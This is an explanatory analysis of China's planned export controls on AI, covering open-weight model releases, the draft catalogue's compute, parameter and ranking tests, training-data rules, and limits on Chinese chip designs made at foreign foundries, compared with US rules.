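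Few organisations can run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of any single AI chip. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, but open weights let them choose which one. The German hospital could pay a European cloud company to run Kimi K3, and Moonshot would never see the records. If China stopped the downloads, foreign hosts could not get new models, and customers would have to deal with the Chinese developer or a partner it chose.

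An issue brief on Chinese open-weight models from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists openness and performance among the most important factors for developers choosing a model. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that losing these models could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than it would hurt the Chinese AI industry. Her argument is most convincing for researchers who study how models work internally, because they cannot do that through an API. A start-up could usually switch to an open model from another country or to a paid service, though the replacement might be weaker or more expensive.

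### Why a control can affect only future releases

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can remove the original from its website but cannot delete the copies or switch them off, and many licences let users pass them on. On 20 July 2026, the day before the Financial Times report, an official from China's industry ministry said that global downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). One developer may download many models, or the same one many times, so this is not a count of users, but even a small fraction of 10 billion would be far too many copies to trace.

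The law would not help much either. The catalogue applies when technology leaves China, so it does not cover a German company that sends its copy of Kimi K3 to a Brazilian partner. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For the Chinese ministries, the obvious chokepoint is just before a release.

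It would also be hard to let people in China download a model while keeping it from foreigners. A website can block foreign internet addresses, but foreigners can get round the block with a virtual private network, and a single user in China can upload the file elsewhere. Meta tried a milder restriction in 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later. China could therefore reliably limit foreign downloads only by limiting open downloads for everyone, including users in China.

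In July, Entrepreneur Asia Pacific said it was unclear whether the planned controls would cover models already available abroad. The October draft excludes public technology, so it would not cover them. These models will still lose value as newer ones overtake them. If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign users would notice little at first, then more with each generation of models they could not download.

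When the July report appeared, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3, so the government could still have kept them in China. Moonshot released them on schedule on 27 July (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). Officials either did not object to the release or were not ready to act on an objection. Reuters and the Financial Times did not name Moonshot among the companies taking part in the talks.

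### The three-tier proposal

Before October, the most specific public idea for such a control was the three-tier scheme from the legal scholars' roundtable in May. The tiers were registration for basic open-source tools, a security review, and keeping the most sensitive models unpublished or inside China. There is no good evidence that officials put the scheme to companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article written during the talks, describes it as an unofficial proposal and separates it from the reported meetings. RANE's summary of what officials discussed does not mention tiers.

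The October draft is also graduated, but it is more lenient at both ends. Developers would not have to register ordinary models once the new catalogue takes effect. A model's size or general ability would make it restricted but never prohibited, so a company could still apply to publish the strongest model in China. The draft's bans on AI depend on other factors, such as the data behind a model or an agent's use in defence.

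The two schemes could treat Z.ai's GLM 5.2 very differently. RANE describes it as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so it would be an obvious candidate for the scholars' top tier. Under the draft, its treatment would depend partly on whether the entry for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery covers general models, which MOFCOM has not explained.

### The tests for a restricted large model

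The draft's entry for the largest models has the code 266504X. Token Runner, which read the annex item by item, gives three tests:

- **Compute:** training the model took at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.
- **Parameters:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Ranking:** the model's capability has reached a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

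荣 explains that a model is restricted if it meets any one of the tests. 玉渊谭天 lists the same three figures but writes "more than" where Token Runner and 荣 have "at least", which matters only for a model exactly at a threshold. The summary at the top of 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the 2 trillion parameters, so a reader could wrongly conclude that every smaller model is unrestricted. A model below all three thresholds can still be restricted because of its training data.

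The ranking test is the vaguest because the annex note, as Token Runner reports it, does not name an evaluation. Some public rankings compare models by users' votes, while others use examinations in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A model might rank eighth in programming and thirtieth overall. If one top-ten place on any well-known list is enough, the test could cover specialised models that nobody considers among the world's best. If it requires a high place on most lists, it might cover only two or three Chinese models.

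It is also unclear what counts as one model. American companies often sell several versions of the same system, so a ranking that lists each version separately could have only three or four companies in its top ten. A Chinese model ranked eleventh on that list might be fifth if each company had only one entry.

A developer that wants to publish a new model's weights on launch day needs to know beforehand whether it needs a licence, but independent evaluators usually have not tested the model by then. The developer could use its own test results, or put the model online first and wait for the rankings. The 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and its open release would have been long enough for rankings to appear. A cautious company would probably apply for a licence whenever it expected its model to score well.

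Because the ranking is judged at the time of export, a model can also stop being controlled when better ones appear. An ordinary licence can take nine weeks of official review, during which a model near the bottom of the top ten might well fall out of it. The compute and parameter thresholds do not adjust in this way, so if models keep growing, 2 trillion parameters may become ordinary and the entry will cover models far from the frontier. MOFCOM promised to update the catalogue and remove technology that is no longer advanced, according to its statement in 华尔街见闻, but parts of the existing list are decades out of date.

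The published accounts also do not specify whether training compute includes later stages, such as practice on tasks with automatic feedback, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. They also do not explain how to count a model that one company builds by further training another company's open weights. The company doing the further training may have used very little compute itself, even though the total for both stages is above the threshold.

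### Applying the tests to four models

荣 applied the tests to four leading Chinese models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific gives Kimi K3's exact size.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Test it meets | Effect of the draft on the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Public | Parameters | None on the public weights |
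| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Public, in an open version | Parameters | None on the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Public | Ranking | None on the public weights |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Closed | Parameters | Licence needed to send the weights abroad |

All four models meet at least one test, but the draft would in practice affect only ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could keep selling foreigners online access to it, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers and an automatic licence to publish the weights. The tests matter mainly for successors to the other three models. A new Moonshot model as large as Kimi K3 would be restricted until the company published it.

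DeepSeek-V4-Pro is well below 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, so under the ranking test DeepSeek would have needed a licence to publish it if the new catalogue had already applied. This is the least certain entry in the table, because 荣 does not name the ranking used, and a model in the top ten in October may drop out before the catalogue takes effect. Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the list would cover, and MOFCOM names none.

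### A large model that needs little compute

The table does not use the compute test, and a model's size alone does not show whether it meets that test. Many very large models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their weights at a time. The usual design, a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The parameters used to process a token are the model's active parameters.

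A common estimate of training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take an imaginary model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as Kimi K3, and suppose that 90 billion of them are active and that the developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. These last two figures are assumptions for the example, not Moonshot's. The estimate is then:

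6 × (9 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.62 × 10^25 operations

This is about a sixth of the compute threshold, although the model is 40% above the parameter threshold. The developer would need about 185 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the model were dense, with all 2.8 trillion parameters active for every token, training on the same 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^26 operations.

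A model can also meet the compute test without meeting the parameter test. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens would take about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is enough for the compute test, but the model would have only a fifth of the parameters needed for the parameter test.

The formula covers only the main stage of training. Later stages can add a lot of compute, but in the sparse example they would have to use about five times as much as the main stage to push the model over the threshold. The parameter test can therefore catch large sparse models that the compute test would miss. This is useful to a regulator whose country's AI companies have limited access to advanced chips and good reason to build models that need less compute.

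However, a developer could easily avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, with little loss in quality. Avoiding the ranking test would mean making a worse model or keeping the model out of public evaluations, and either would hurt sales. The draft may therefore depend mainly on the ranking test, which is the least clearly defined.

### Ways of serving foreign customers

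For a restricted model, the licence that a company needs depends on how it serves its customers abroad. The MOFCOM spokesperson's basic criterion was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The spokesperson's examples fall into three groups:

| Treatment under the draft | Ways of serving foreign customers |
|---|---|
| No licence | API; apps and websites; software that the company hosts and rents out online; light versions on the customer's device |
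| Automatic licence | New open-source release; deployment on the company's own cloud abroad |
| Ordinary licence | Other local deployment abroad, such as on a customer's servers |

ChinaTechNews notes that the exclusion for online services applies even when the services run on a restricted model. This is consistent with the fuller accounts of the July report, in which foreigners would remain customers. The exclusion also makes it look unlikely for now that China will limit foreign access to closed models, the harshest possibility in the earlier Reuters report.

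The line between an online service and a deployment abroad is less clear than it appears in the table. Suppose Alibaba offers a restricted model to customers in Indonesia through an API. If their requests go to servers in China, the weights stay there and Alibaba needs no licence. If Alibaba puts a copy in its own data centre in Singapore to speed up responses, customers use the same API, but the weights have left China. The most natural reading is that Alibaba then needs an automatic licence to move the copy, even though it needs none to sell the service.

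A start-up without its own data centres might rent servers abroad from Amazon or a larger Chinese company. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for a company's own cloud abroad and similar situations in which the risk is "relatively controllable". On a strict reading, that promise excludes servers that belong to Amazon, so the start-up would need an ordinary licence where Alibaba would get an automatic one. The ministries could avoid this difference by considering who controls the files instead of who owns the servers.

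Light versions on a customer's device are an exception to the spokesperson's own criterion, because at least some weights leave China. The exception probably exists because a model small enough for a phone or a car is much weaker than the original. Kimi K3 is too large for a phone, so "light" presumably refers to a much smaller model made from the large one. The statement sets no maximum size, so a version that runs on a single powerful office computer might count either as a light version or as local deployment, which needs a licence.

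The ordinary licence applies to cases like that of the Brazilian telecoms company that wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines. The Shanghai developer needs one to give the company the weights under a confidential contract. If the developer instead publishes the same weights for the whole world, MOFCOM promises an almost immediate automatic licence. The difference makes much more sense as industrial and foreign policy than as a way to keep powerful models out of dangerous hands, since Beijing wants to promote Chinese open-source AI abroad and watch private transfers of technology. A developer could use the difference by publishing its model and charging the customer for installation and support, although it would give up the chance to sell the weights.

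Leaving APIs uncontrolled also lets developers copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this to its closed models. A foreign company could do the same to a Chinese model through its API. The provider can forbid this in its contract and block suspicious accounts, but the catalogue's control on weights would not stop it. Distillation rarely reproduces all of the original's abilities, so withholding the weights still protects some of them.

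### The American rule of 2025

The United States planned to control model weights before China did. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, covered advanced AI chips and the weights of some closed models. It used the same compute threshold as the Chinese draft, 10^26 operations, but had no test based on parameters or ranking.

The American rule was less strict about open models because it did not cover published weights. A company could release a new open-weight model without a licence, however much compute it had used for training. If Moonshot had been an American company under the 2025 rule, it could have released Kimi K3 without a licence, whereas the Chinese draft would have required it to get an automatic one.

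The American rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. No account of the Chinese draft mentions a similar exemption, although state researchers had suggested in March 2026 that the government check whether buyers could get a technology elsewhere. A Chinese company might therefore need an ordinary licence to install a closed model abroad even if a stronger one was free to download.

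玉渊谭天 instead emphasises that the American framework treated countries differently, whereas the Chinese catalogue does not single any out. That is accurate for the text of the rules, but Chinese officials can still consider the buyer when they decide an application.

The American rule offers little guidance on how a control of this kind works, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The US order restricting Mythos and Fable in June 2026 went further than the Chinese draft would, because it stopped foreigners from using the models even over the internet.

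### Open releases since October

Chinese companies have continued to publish weights since the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, and Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. The registration rule has evidently not stopped the release of strong models. These releases are weaker evidence of how the future licence will affect publication, because registration requires no approval.

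Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times that Beijing is not closing off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. The automatic licence for new releases is consistent with both parts of that conclusion. In July, Gradient Flow advised companies not to assume that every future Chinese model would be released worldwide, immediately and with downloadable weights. It recommended keeping a backup provider and expected the earliest real signal to come from how the big Chinese labs release their next models.

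Kimi K3's weights were released 11 days after the model launched as an online service. If the gap between launch and weight release grows at several companies after the catalogue takes effect, officials may be holding back releases. A single closed model would be much weaker evidence, since Baidu had already kept ERNIE 5.0 closed before the draft existed, and a company may decide it can earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away.

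## Training data

MOFCOM also asked the AI companies about data, presumably because a company with the right data can train a strong model without seeing a rival's weights. The July report said little about this proposal. Reuters' summary in The Express Tribune has only half a sentence on it, about limiting the transfer of "key data" for training, and does not define the term.

Chinese law has classes for "important data" and, above it, "core data", but not for "key data", which may be a loose translation of either. In October, Global Times translated "core data" as "national key sensitive data". If the officials meant important data, they were discussing limits on data that already needed government approval to leave the country. If they meant data that is especially useful for training, the idea was mostly new, because China's data laws take no account of how much a dataset would help a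 competitor.

### Which data could be meant

In their survey *大语言模型训练数据*, 鞠一鸣 and 马欢欢 (2024) distinguish the huge collections of text used for pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict what comes next, from the smaller sets used for fine-tuning, which adjusts its behaviour. They attribute ChatGPT's breakthrough partly to fine-tuning on a large amount of high-quality data labelled by people. The Chinese national standard GB/T 45652—2025, in force since November 2025, sets separate security requirements for pre-training and fine-tuning data.

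Limits on raw text would achieve little, because most of it comes from public web pages, books and code, and a foreign company can collect the Chinese web itself. The exceptions are collections that were never online, such as a publisher's archive or a hospital's records.

Curated sets are a better target. Fifty thousand mathematics problems with solutions written out by teachers would fit in an email but cost a great deal to produce again. Data for robots is even harder to replace. *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of wanted datasets from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, includes recordings of people operating robots by remote control, which can't be scraped from the web. Each recording should combine camera video with the written instruction, the path of the movement and the state of the robot. For robot hands, the bureau also wants touch data, with sensors synchronised to within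 16 milliseconds.

Records of AI agents at work are also hard for outsiders to get. When an agent fixes a bug, its log shows which files it opened, which commands it ran and whether the fix worked. The developer can train the next agent on the successful attempts. A company with millions of users accumulates such logs quickly. Officials might want to keep them in China because they are useful for training and because they often contain customers' code and documents.

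A strong model's outputs are also training data, but banning their export as a dataset would do little while foreigners can collect them through an API for distillation. Export limits would therefore matter most for curated datasets and agent logs.

### The rules already in force

The Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by the harm its leak or misuse could cause. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and the law calls for the strictest management of it. A 2024 State Council regulation defines the next class, important data, as data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Exporting important data illegally can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan.

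These definitions are broad, so regulators draw up more specific lists, usually starting from companies' own judgement of which data is important. Under Shanghai's trial measures on data exports, for example, companies classify their data, and industry regulators use the results to compile catalogues of important data, which they file with a national coordinating body. Jiangsu's trial measures also require companies to identify and declare their important data.

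A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before sending important data out of China. The same applies to personal information, generally when it concerns more than a million people, with a lower limit for sensitive details. For smaller amounts, Beijing's trial measures on data exports allow the less demanding options of filing a standard contract with the regulator or obtaining a certification.

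Han Kun's *千山叠璋，百川赴海* (2024) explains that the city of Beijing's first list of controlled data for its free-trade zone covered five fields: AI training data, cars, medicine, retail and aviation.

Suppose a company in the zone develops self-driving software and wants to train a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, where it can get better chips. Its data is video from cars driving around Chinese cities. 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025) classes video of the street as important data if it shows faces, number plates or road signs. The company must then:

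1. identify the footage as important data and declare it;
2. assess the risks of the transfer itself, and agree with the data centre in writing on how to protect the footage;
3. apply through the city's internet regulator to the CAC, which normally has 45 working days to decide once it accepts the application;
4. apply again if the purpose or the recipient changes, or when the approval expires after three years.

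All this applies even though the company owns the data, will own the model and sells nothing to a foreigner. Reuters' sentence leaves unclear whether officials were worried about data going abroad or about Chinese companies training there, but the distinction matters less because a company that trains abroad on data from China has to send the data there first.

The company could try to avoid the assessment by blurring faces and number plates. In the previous year's list, 北京市商务局's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), this entry covered only footage that had not been processed to national requirements. But blurring removes useful information, since a pedestrian's face shows a driver whether the pedestrian has seen the car. It also doesn't help with footage of the surroundings of military sites and government offices, which the 2025 list covers separately.

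The teachers' mathematics solutions, by contrast, contain no personal information and endanger nobody, so under the data rules a company may send them anywhere.

The State Council's regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, come closer to the July proposal. They forbid investors to export or use technology whose export China bans, together with "related data". The law firm Zhong Lun (中伦, 2026) adds that investors need permission for restricted technology and its related data, and that they may not get round the rule by sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff. "Related data" could plausibly include the data behind a listed model. If so, each new AI entry in the catalogue would also restrict some datasets, at least for companies investing abroad.

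### The October draft: from datasets to models

The ministries' October draft uses training data to decide which models to control. Among large models offered as a service, it would prohibit the export of those trained on China's core data and restrict the export of those trained on its important data, according to 荣. These entries apply regardless of a model's compute, parameter count or ranking, so they could cover a fairly weak model. None of the main accounts of the draft describes a general control on exporting training data itself.

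An industry researcher quoted by Global Times summarized this by saying that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" are restricted. The ministries graded the data by importance, but this wording suggests that they graded the models.

| Data | Sending the data abroad today | Exporting a model trained on it, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | Stricter controls than for important data | Prohibited |
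| Important data | Security assessment | Licence, automatic in favoured situations |
| Personal information | Assessment, standard contract or certification, with some exemptions | No limit based on the data |
| Other data | Generally free | No limit based on the data |

A company that wants to send important data abroad faces a review of nine weeks or more. If it trains a model on the same data and releases the weights as open source, MOFCOM promises an automatic licence almost at once. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so some of the data could leave China faster inside a model than in a file. The CAC might argue that the data rules still apply to anything the model has memorised, but the draft's near-immediate approval leaves little time to check.

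The rules for online services that use models trained on core data are unclear. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the spokesperson's assurance that API access is not a technology export, but the assurance refers to restricted models and does not mention prohibited ones. The service should be allowed under the spokesperson's basic criterion because the model stays in China, though a cautious company would still ask before offering it.

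Read literally, the words "offered as a service" exclude a model that a state laboratory trains on core data and keeps for its own staff, although such a model may be at least as sensitive as a commercial one. Laws on state secrets would probably fill much of that gap.

The Ministry of Commerce's announcement excludes public technology from the controls, with no exception for models trained on core data. A company that registered and published such a model before the new catalogue took effect could therefore argue that the ban no longer applied to the model.

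### How anyone could tell what a model was trained on

A model's weights don't include a list of the documents it was trained on. Outsiders can test a model for traces of its training data, with mixed results. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 to produce large amounts of text and searched it for passages the model had memorised. They found hundreds, some of which had appeared in only one training document. The passages included names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

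That method can prove that a model was trained on a particular text, but failing to extract the text doesn't prove that it wasn't. Other tests use a model's predictions to infer whether a given passage was in its training data. Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that such tests did barely better than guessing in most settings. A customs officer or licensing official with only the weights could therefore rarely show that a model fell under either entry.

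Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies that offer such services to the public must explain the sources, scale, types and labelling of their training data when inspectors require it. Companies that hold important data should also have identified it already. The disclosure rule can work reasonably well for a power company that trains a model on its own grid records, because the company knows what data it has.

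It works less well when a developer relies on data or models from others. A start-up may buy a dataset from a broker who doesn't know where all of it came from, or build on another company's open weights without any information about the original training. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, is a harder case. If the older model was trained on core data, the new one may have learned some of what that data contained without ever processing it. Under the wording that 荣 gives, it is unclear whether this counts as training on core data.

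A company can also keep sensitive data out of training. It could store the records in a database in China and have the model look them up when a user asks a question. The company could then export the model without the database.

### When only a little of the data is sensitive

As 荣 describes them, neither data-based entry sets a minimum share of the training data. Read literally, this means one important document among trillions of words would be enough to restrict a model. Developers who train on large collections of web pages and images could hardly rule that out, so many would have to either apply for a licence they may not need or risk going without one.

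A minimum percentage of sensitive data would not solve the problem. In a pre-training collection of 30 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 300 million tokens, enough for 6,000 technical reports of 50,000 tokens each. If those reports described weaknesses in the electricity grid, the model could be very sensitive even though almost all of its data was harmless. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because a small dataset used at the end of training can greatly change what a model does well. It would make more sense to judge a model by whether it can reproduce the sensitive material or answer questions that depend on it, although officials would then need to test each model.

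Developers can reduce the problem by training a general model on ordinary data and adding the important data only in a final stage. They can then keep the final version in China and export the earlier one, provided the earlier one meets none of the other tests. A company that mixed the important data into pre-training would have to retrain the model from the beginning to get a version without it. The entries therefore give companies a good reason to keep sensitive data separate, but this does not help with models they have already trained.

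The lists of important data also change. Beijing's 2024 list covered geographical information and traffic data about sensitive areas such as military zones. The 2025 edition added street images of those areas, along with data that could reveal such information when combined and analysed. The published accounts of the draft leave unclear whether a model trained in 2024 on street images that were not yet listed would count as trained on important data.

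## Chip designs and overseas manufacturers such as TSMC

The third proposal in the July report concerned who may manufacture chips that Chinese companies design. Reuters' summary in The Express Tribune describes limits on advanced chips made from Chinese designs, but Tom's Hardware describes a ban on Chinese designers using TSMC and other foreign manufacturers.

An export restriction would apply to the design, so Alibaba would need permission to send an advanced AI chip design to Taiwan, but not to order a simple controller chip there. The restriction would not apply if a subsidiary's engineers had designed the AI chip in Singapore, because no technology would leave China. A ban on using TSMC would apply to the company and cover all three cases. The catalogue could not impose such a ban, because it governs only technology leaving China. The July report named the catalogue as the likely instrument,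 so the narrower version, an export restriction, is probably right.

The proposal also named Qualcomm, which owns no foundry, plausibly because some chip companies develop custom chips for other firms. The customer supplies the part of the design it cares most about, and the chip company adds the rest, orders the chips from a foundry and sells them to the customer. Broadcom has long done this for Google, and Qualcomm agreed in 2025 to buy Alphawave, a British company with a custom-chip business. If ByteDance gave a design to such a partner, the partner would place the order with TSMC, and a rule aimed only at foundries would miss it. This explanation is a guess, since none of the accounts of the July report mentions such a deal.

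### From design to finished chip

An advanced chip passes through five main stages:

1. **Design.** Engineers decide what the chip should do and describe its circuits in code, using specialised software and often some ready-made blocks licensed from other companies.
2. **Layout.** Software turns the code into a map of transistors and wires. The map has to follow the foundry's process design kit, a set of rules and measurements for one manufacturing process.
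3. **Tape-out.** The designer sends the finished layout files to the foundry.
4. **Manufacture.** The foundry makes masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them to build the circuits on a silicon wafer. It usually runs a small trial batch first.
5. **Packaging.** A packaging company, or the foundry itself, cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies and mounts them so that they can connect to other parts. AI chips usually have high-bandwidth memory mounted beside them.

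Governments can control these stages separately. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists design, design software, masks and advanced packaging as distinct parts of the supply chain. The useful point for China to apply controls is tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design files to the manufacturer. Before then, most of the technology flows into China, because the Chinese designer receives the process design kit from Taiwan. Afterwards, the files are on TSMC's computers, and China can no longer control them through the catalogue.

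The layout files show the shapes in each layer of the chip but don't include the original code or the engineers' notes. TSMC can manufacture a chip from them but would have to work hard to understand or change the design. It also sells no chips of its own and would lose its customers if it misused their files. Stopping tape-outs in Taiwan would therefore do little to protect Chinese design secrets and much more to steer orders towards Chinese foundries. A custom-chip partner poses a greater risk because it may need the original code.

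### What foreign foundries could still make

By July 2026 American rules had already stopped much of what MOFCOM was discussing. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when Washington barred foreign foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei still obtained chips through other companies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the American rules. The newsletter SemiAnalysis blames TSMC for not checking its customers carefully enough, and names the Chinese design firms Bitmain and Sophgo as one route by which Huawei got the dies.

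In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that TSMC had told Chinese customers it would stop making their AI chips at 7 nanometres (nm) and below. These figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on a list of foreign organisations to which Taiwanese companies may not export controlled goods without a permit. The listing makes it harder for SMIC to get Taiwanese materials and equipment, which hinders any plan to bring chip orders back to China.

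For chips other than Huawei's, the main American rule, which dates from January 2025, presumes that a logic chip made at 16nm or below is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer explains in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) that a Chinese designer had three ways to rebut this presumption. It could ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance to classify the chip as uncontrolled, or it could have the foundry or an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Makers of car and server chips adjusted their designs to stay below that number.

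On 19 November 2026 a new American rule removed the two transistor checks for designers with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the restriction depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a designer cannot avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country. The announcement by BIS (2026) presents the rule as a measure on remote access to American chips and does not mention foundries.

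| Chinese design | Foreign foundry before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Any Huawei chip covered by the 2020 rule | Only with a US licence | Only with a US licence |
| Data-centre AI chip above the US limits | Only with a US licence | Only with a US licence |
| Other chip at 16nm or below, under 30 billion transistors | Yes, after a transistor check | Only with a BIS classification or a US licence |
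| Chip that BIS has classified as uncontrolled | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chip at 28nm or 40nm | Yes | Yes |

The third row includes the main processors of expensive phones, driver-assistance chips, and the signal processors in fast optical links between servers. Some of these signal processors have only a few billion transistors but lost the exemption because they use 5nm or 7nm processes.

*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) described an immediate effect on phones, televisions and cars, which TSMC did not confirm. The Economic Observer reported that two Chinese companies, ASR Microelectronics and SigmaStar, told investors that BIS had already classified their advanced chips and that production was continuing. ASR denied a claim that TSMC had cut off its supply below 12nm. Reports about Samsung, the other large foreign option, are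 also uncertain. Industry sources quoted by 第一财经 said that a rumour of sweeping new customer checks at Samsung was inaccurate, but agreed that access to foreign foundries was getting tighter.

Sources disagree somewhat about how many AI chips were still being made abroad before November. McGuire writes that American controls force all production of Chinese AI chips into China. But according to a photo caption in 财新网's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung and TSMC. These accounts can both be nearly right, because the strongest AI chips had to come from Chinese foundries, while designers could have weaker chips made abroad if they stayed under the American limits.

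Of the three companies named in the July proposal, Huawei would therefore have been affected least, because it had already lost almost all access to TSMC. Alibaba and ByteDance could still have lost foreign production of smaller chips. For the best AI chips, a Chinese restriction would have mattered mainly if the United States later relaxed its own, since it could then have kept orders at SMIC. Such a change was plausible, as the Trump administration had announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

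### Whether SMIC could take the orders

According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC would have enough orders to pay for research and expansion, but Chinese companies would get better hardware from TSMC. There is a good case for accepting the worse hardware for a while, because foundries learn by producing, and large AI chips are what SMIC most needs practice making. Guaranteed customers would also make it safer to invest in new lines. Foreign supply can also disappear quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS made it public. MetaX, a Chinese AI chip company that had largely moved its C600 series to domestic manufacturing, was in a much safer position than competitors still transferring their designs.

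However, SMIC did not lack orders in 2026. The Economic Observer reports that SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, and that the company slowed its own research runs to make room for urgent customer orders. This weakens the argument that more orders would speed up its progress. Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, ran at 102.9%, and its president said it could not meet at least half of demand. These figures cover all processes, most of them older. Capacity for advanced processes was even tighter. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the research firm ICTIME, told the newspaper that Chinese foundries had allocated nearly all their capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half.

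Spending more money would not solve this quickly. SMIC's co-chief executive said that popular equipment took 16 to 24 months to arrive and that scarce equipment took longer. The company's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because some machines were late.

McGuire's estimates of the computing power at stake date from December 2025, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. The median case takes the high end of published estimates for Huawei's 2025 output and assumes growth after that, and the high case doubles it.

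| Year | Huawei AI chips, median case | Huawei AI chips, high case | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |

In the high case for 2026, Huawei makes almost a third as many chips as Nvidia but supplies only 4% as much computing power. McGuire attributes the difference largely to SMIC, whose most advanced process was then 7nm. Nvidia last used 7nm for an AI chip released in 2020. McGuire argues for keeping American controls and so has a reason to stress Chinese weakness, but doubling the published estimates works against that argument. The comparison also leaves out every other Chinese company, which is a bigger limitation. A supply-chain source told the Economic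 Observer that Huawei would still have the largest share of Chinese AI chip deliveries in 2027, with Alibaba second.

Large AI chips also use up a foundry's capacity much faster than phone chips do. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 640 phone-sized dies of 1 square centimetre, or about 90 AI dies of 6 square centimetres. Suppose defects fall at random, with 0.2 per square centimetre on average. A common estimate of the share of dies without a defect is:

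yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

For the phone chip this gives e^(−0.2), or 82%, or about 524 good dies per wafer. For the AI chip it gives e^(−1.2), or 30%, or about 27 good dies. The AI die is six times as large, but the foundry gets only about a twentieth as many good ones. If each finished AI chip needs two dies, the wafer yields 13 chips. The defect rate here is an assumption, not SMIC's figure, and companies can sell some flawed dies as slower versions. Still, halving the defect rate in this example would raise the number of good AI dies from 27 to about 50, which shows why improving quality matters as much as adding wafers.

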